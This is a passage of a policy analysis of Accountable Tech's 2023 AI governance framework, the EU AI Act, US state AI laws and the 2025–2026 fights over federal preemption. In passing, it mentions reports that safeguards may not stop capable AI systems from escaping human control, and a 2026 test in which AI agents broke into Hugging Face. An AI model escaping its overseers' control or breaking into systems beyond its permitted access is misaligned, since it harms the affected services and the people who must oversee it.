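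"Zero Trust AI Governance" acknowledges that a disease-detection tool, a hiring system and a general-purpose language model need "substantially different testing", and its detailed requirements are milder than its slogan. A company would have to look for reasonably foreseeable harms and propose ways to reduce them "where that is possible". This standard of care is demanding, but a company could meet it without proving that a model is harmless. The framework does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable.

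In Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind said that any safety standard for releasing AI would need tools for working out what a system can do and where it goes wrong. Such tools have improved but are still not good enough for the worst risks. According to a report on nine companies, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), existing measures are inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. The institute behind the report has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and several of its panellists share that concern. If they are right, a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on the most capable models, which some people would welcome but the coalition never said it wanted.

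### Small firms, audits and extinction warnings

Drug approval costs so much that large companies dominate the industry, and the same could happen with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the general case against early regulation, citing the risk that industry will capture its regulators, and argues for letting courts develop the law case by case. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, raised a related concern in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, saying that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that leaves companies free of real liability.

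Lehrich answered that lawmakers could adjust the rules to a company's size and place in the supply chain, so that a firm building on someone else's model would have different duties from the model's developer. Developers using open-source models would still have to follow the rules. This is sensible, but every adjustment adds the kind of complexity that the coalition said helps big companies.

European figures suggest that paperwork alone need not keep small firms out. The European Commission put the extra cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A startup with one product could probably afford that, though it could not afford anything like clinical trials.

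The framework criticizes regulation based on auditing, yet it requires audits every year. Its main complaint is about audits that companies conduct themselves or buy from contractors, and about relying on them as the primary safeguard. The audits it requires are independent, and they come after approval and in addition to the prohibitions. It leaves open who pays for them, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company would also be a contractor.

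The coalition's position on human extinction has a similar tension. It accused industry leaders of playing up the threat to delay action on present harms, then cited "existential risk in the longer term" as a reason to regulate AI as strictly as medicine. West explained this suspicion of industry leaders in an August 2023 interview with Vox, excerpted by the AI Now Institute. She said OpenAI asked for regulation of future systems or of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

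The two positions are compatible if the point is that executives should accept the consequences of their own warnings. A company that believes its product might end humanity has little basis for objecting to safety tests. But the framework does little to address that danger. It has no rule on securing model weights against theft, although even the voluntary commitments included one, and no rule specifically on systems that escape their developers' control. Most of its concrete duties concern discrimination, privacy, deception and market power.

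The drug comparison could also have supported requiring approval for dangerous AI experiments, since a drug company needs permission before its first human trial, long before it sells anything. Such a rule might have covered the 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The coalition asked companies to demonstrate compliance "throughout all stages of development", but the approval it described was for release.

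### The framework and the law in late 2026

The EU has come closest to the coalition's prohibitions, although its law grew out of a separate process that began before 2023. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, starts in December 2026. The EU bans are mostly narrower:

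| The coalition's demand | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ban social scoring | Banned |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned in workplaces and education |
| Ban predictive policing | Banned for predicting crimes by individuals |
| Ban remote biometric identification | Banned for live police use in public places, with exceptions |
| Ban fully automated hiring | Allowed, but hiring software counts as high-risk |
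| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Required since August 2026 |
| Bar cloud providers from owning large AI products | No such rule |

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet standards for risk management, data and human oversight, similar to the coalition's burden of proof. For hiring software, however, the company generally does the assessment itself, the arrangement the coalition trusted least. In June 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of these duties. The new date for systems such as hiring tools is December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, complained that the EU had only given itself more time.

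American federal law contains none of the five bans and no general duty to prove an AI system safe before release. In 2025, Congress did make it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual deepfakes, one of the narrower prohibitions in the framework. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of other AI bills. The White House has published its own policy framework. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on it, found that its proposals on protecting children make only one concrete request, for age checks on AI platforms.

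States have gone further while resisting federal attempts to override their laws. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, due to start on January 1, 2027, will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors. The state's draft rules also call for meaningful human review.

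That is close to what the coalition wanted for applicants, but enforcement is uncertain. The state suspended it after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over an earlier version of the law (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general has said early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply.

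Independent testing has made some progress. Under an EU code of practice, developers of models posing "systemic risks" should give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In 2026, California passed a law setting up "Independent Verification Organizations" to test the most advanced models before release. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubted that such laws can keep up with the technology.

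EPIC has since focused more on liability. With the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, it drafted a model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*. The bill treats chatbots as products and compares their makers to the makers of faulty airbags. Under this approach, no one has to prove in advance that a chatbot is harmless. But an injured person usually has to bring a case, and in 2023 the coalition had objected to putting that burden on people who had already been harmed.

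## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Accountable Tech campaigned against this moratorium until July 1, when the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. About six weeks later, the group announced that it was closing.

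### What the moratorium would have blocked

A House committee approved the moratorium on May 14. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The key clause was Section 43201(c), which appears in full in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process that used machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced a decision, so an ordinary credit score would probably have qualified.

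The House exempted laws with criminal penalties. It also exempted laws meant mainly to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits, as long as the laws placed no special burdens on AI.

Supporters of the moratorium said that general laws would survive. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists consumer protection, civil rights, product recalls and common-law claims among the laws that states could still have used under a later version. The House wording gave those laws weaker protection. Read literally, it exempted a civil law only if the law both treated AI like comparable technology and was mainly intended to promote AI's use, and no civil rights law has that purpose. A court might have let such laws stand by ruling that they do not "regulate" AI, but a company accused of discrimination could have argued that the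 moratorium blocked them.

Suppose again that a company sells software that scores job applicants. A state could not have made the vendor explain a low score or offer a human review if those duties applied only to automated systems, but it could still have prosecuted the vendor under a criminal law. A state could therefore have saved some of its rules by making it a crime to break them, which the industry did not want.

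EPIC and more than 100 other organisations wrote to House leaders on May 19. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". The exemption for criminal penalties, a late addition to the House text, answered part of that objection but did not protect the civil rules that made up most of what states had passed or proposed on hiring, lending and chatbots.

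### Broadband money and the five-year compromise

The bill was budget reconciliation legislation, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in such bills that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach.

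The money came from a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband internet access, to which Cruz added $500 million for AI infrastructure. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the revised version barred states that regulated AI from using only the new $500 million. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions* that the federal government could take back broadband money it had already committed and attach the AI condition when it paid the money out again. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also thought funding for the whole programme was probably at risk.

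Under Cruz's reading the moratorium was close to optional, because the new fund came to only $10 million per state if divided equally among the 50, and a state that cared about its AI laws could easily have refused that. Under Cantwell's reading the whole programme was at stake, about $850 million per state, and few states could have afforded to reject the moratorium.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also objected, because her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, likeness or voice. But these laws were exempt only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the new text did not seem to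 protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt, and they expected a lot of litigation.

Whether the ELVIS Act passed the test would have depended on what a court compared its burden on AI with. EPIC (2025) argued that the act would fail because a law against voice cloning burdens AI more than it burdens other technology. R Street pointed out that the clause also mentioned what a state reasonably needed to achieve a law's purposes. If a court measured the burden against those purposes, the act might well pass, but Tennessee would not have known until a judge ruled.

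Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She, Cantwell and two other senators proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Every senator except Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to do so early on July 1.

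### Petitions, letters and New York's AI bill

Accountable Tech did not sign the May 19 letter. Its public campaign became visible on June 4, when it announced a petition with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. More than 25,000 people had already signed, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). The petitioners wanted states to keep the power to respond to online harms and AI, and mentioned threats to young people, scams against older people, and the position of workers and artists.

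Alison Rice, Accountable Tech's campaigns director, took a harder line than the petition. In MacKenzie's announcement, *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, she called the ban "a gift to Big Tech, full stop" and said blocking state action "for a day or a decade" would hurt consumers. On that view, there was no point in bargaining over the number of years, as Blackburn later did.

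By June 17 the petition had passed 60,000 signatures, and Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and other groups had joined in running it. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025), the organisers asked senators to strip the ban from the bill. The signatures averaged about 1,200 per state, which shows that the groups could find supporters but would not have worried many senators.

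Polling was more impressive, though not quite as clear as the campaigners suggested. More than four in five voters agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but few people would object to that wording. The same poll found that nearly three-quarters wanted both the states and the federal government to set rules, which is evidence of opposition to a ban on state laws but not to a federal law.

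Accountable Tech also signed at least three joint letters to congressional leaders. On June 27, the signatories warned that the definitions were so vague that states might hesitate to regulate other technology. On June 30, more than 130 organisations criticised the Blackburn-Cruz compromise. They argued that laws written for AI burden AI by design, and that many states would turn down their share of $500 million, so companies would still face different rules in different states. After the vote, Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute signed a third letter opposing any revival of the moratorium. The signatories also asked for AI products to be tested before and after release, as in the drug and car industries. This was a milder form of the demand in the 2023 framework.

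While the group defended state laws in Washington, it was also promoting a new one in New York, the RAISE Act, which applied to the largest AI developers. In a June 20 statement (Accountable Tech, 2025), Gill said the act would require them to publish safety reports, disclose safety incidents and plan for avoiding catastrophes. She urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it immediately. The bill focused on dangers such as automated crime and biological weapons, which the 2023 framework had barely addressed. But it demanded much less of companies than the framework's burden of proof did, because they could comply by writing and following a safety plan.

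After the Senate vote, Gill called the result "a critical victory for tech safety". She said in Accountable Tech (2025) that states had "both the right and the responsibility to lead where Washington has fallen behind", and that Congress had tried to stop them when it had not passed "even basic AI safeguards" itself. Lehrich had complained in 2023 about how far behind Congress was, but he had not argued in his published remarks, as Gill did, that the states should act in its place. Gill also warned the House not to revive the ban under another name.

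### The case for one national rule

The industry's main argument was that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. After the vote, Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association told Axios that startups now faced "a chaotic patchwork of state laws" (*How advocates killed the AI moratorium*, 2025). Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-backed American Edge Project, said China would benefit. Supporters of the moratorium in Congress argued that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

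This was a poor defence of the moratorium, which contained no national safety standard. Companies would have gone from facing many rules to almost none. Congress would also have had less reason to write any, because the industry would already have had its relief. Blackburn made a similar point when she said Congress should first pass its own child safety and privacy laws. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many other industries already operate under different state and local rules.

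It is a much better argument for a real national standard. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for every state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for everyone. People in Texas have no vote in New York or California, so Gill's objection that the moratorium was "anti-democratic" applies to that outcome too. Accountable Tech had also warned in its own framework that elaborate compliance schemes help the biggest companies and burden small ones. Fifty different schemes would presumably make this worse.

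Dividing regulation between the federal government and the states is one way to reconcile these concerns. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states handling matters that affect their own residents. But the same AI system can raise both kinds of issue.

States can also reduce the differences between their laws without action by Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, praised the final law for largely matching California's. The similarity made compliance easier for developers. It also probably means that the law differed from the bill Gill had praised in June.

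### Who defeated the moratorium

The moratorium had more support among senators than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Tillis voted no because he was opposing every amendment on principle. The decisive change came earlier, when Blackburn left the deal and Cruz no longer had enough votes.

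Conservatives probably did the most to defeat the ban on state AI laws. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, state lawmakers and activists, many of whom distrusted Big Tech because they believed social media companies had suppressed conservative speech. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators against an "AI amnesty", and said he had also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Inside Privacy reported that 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed Cruz's proposal. Compared with these opponents, Accountable Tech, a progressive group with ties to Hillary Clinton, had little influence over a Republican senator from Tennessee.

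According to Axios, advocacy groups drew attention to the risk to the full $42 billion in broadband money, which led the parliamentarian to look harder at Cruz's proposal. The groups also criticised the compromise for what they said was a loophole threatening Tennessee's protections for children and artists, and Blackburn then withdrew. Accountable Tech had signed a letter with that argument on the day the deal collapsed, but it was one of more than 130 signatories, and four other organisations were listed first.

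Accountable Tech's most distinctive contribution was helping to start the petition. Gill claimed only that the group had "joined dozens of organizations" in sending calls and messages to senators, which seems about right. The moratorium would almost certainly have failed even without Accountable Tech, though it might have survived if all similar groups had stayed out of the fight.

### The closure

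Gill's July 1 statement on the vote is the newest item in Accountable Tech's *Newsroom*. On August 14, 2025, the group announced that it was winding down and would focus its remaining efforts on Design It For Us, the youth coalition it had worked with to test Instagram's Teen Accounts.

In *A message from Accountable Tech*, a letter to supporters, Gill wrote that the group was stopping "not because the fight is over" but because young people, who had grown up with Big Tech and experienced its harms, should lead it. She asked supporters to join Design It For Us. This explains who would take over, but not why Accountable Tech had to close, since it could have supported the coalition while continuing its own work. Gill did not mention money, and too little about the group's finances was ever public to show whether it had any difficulty.

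Gill's list of achievements included the campaign against surveillance advertising and the investigations of Google and Instagram. She did not mention the Zero Trust framework or the defeat of the moratorium six weeks earlier. The group had taken up AI late in its five years, and Gill evidently considered it a smaller part of the group's record.

She did not mention Lehrich either. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium or on any later attempt at federal preemption, and it is unclear what post he has held since the group closed. His earlier remarks do not show which side he would take, because someone who wants Congress to regulate AI could support a strong federal law that replaces state laws, or could want states to keep the right to pass stricter ones.

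### Preemption after Accountable Tech

Gill correctly predicted that the fight would continue. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to use broadband funds as leverage, much as Cruz had tried to do.

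An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on what courts decide and whether states give in to the threat of losing money. New York did not give in, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), another group critical of Big Tech, called the signing a "rebuke" to the industry's influence in the White House.

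The next serious proposal in Congress came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the override came with other federal legislation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, and *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* has sections on AI fraud, the impersonation of federal officials and training for workers.

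| Proposal | Length | State laws at risk |
|---|---|---|
| House text, May 2025 | 10 years | Most laws regulating AI or automated decisions |
| Senate version, June 2025 | 10 years | Much the same, as a condition for broadband money |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | Much the same, with uncertain exemptions for children and artists |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws regulating the development of AI models |

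The 2026 draft would probably weaken the RAISE Act, which regulates model developers, more than Colorado's rules on how banks and employers use AI. This division is more sensible than the House's in 2025, because models are sold everywhere, while each hiring decision is made in a particular place. But it would keep states from regulating model developers, which is where they had begun to address catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

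Opponents again used letters and petitions. Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with an Ohio Republican and ARI to organise a letter from state legislators, who objected to overriding state laws on model development without first creating comprehensive federal protections (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*). In a separate petition, more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters asked Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws (MacKenzie, *Voters Warn Trahan*). ARI, Public Citizen and Design It For Us supported this petition, as they had the one in 2025. There is no sign that Congress had passed the Obernolte-Trahan draft by early December 2026.

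Alan Butler, executive director of EPIC, which co-wrote the 2023 framework, warned during the 2025 fight that a five-year pause would only give developers time to tell Congress that their systems were "too complex to regulate", an excuse Lehrich had rejected when he presented the framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot override state law, but an agency sometimes can, by issuing a valid regulation that Congress has given it the power to make.
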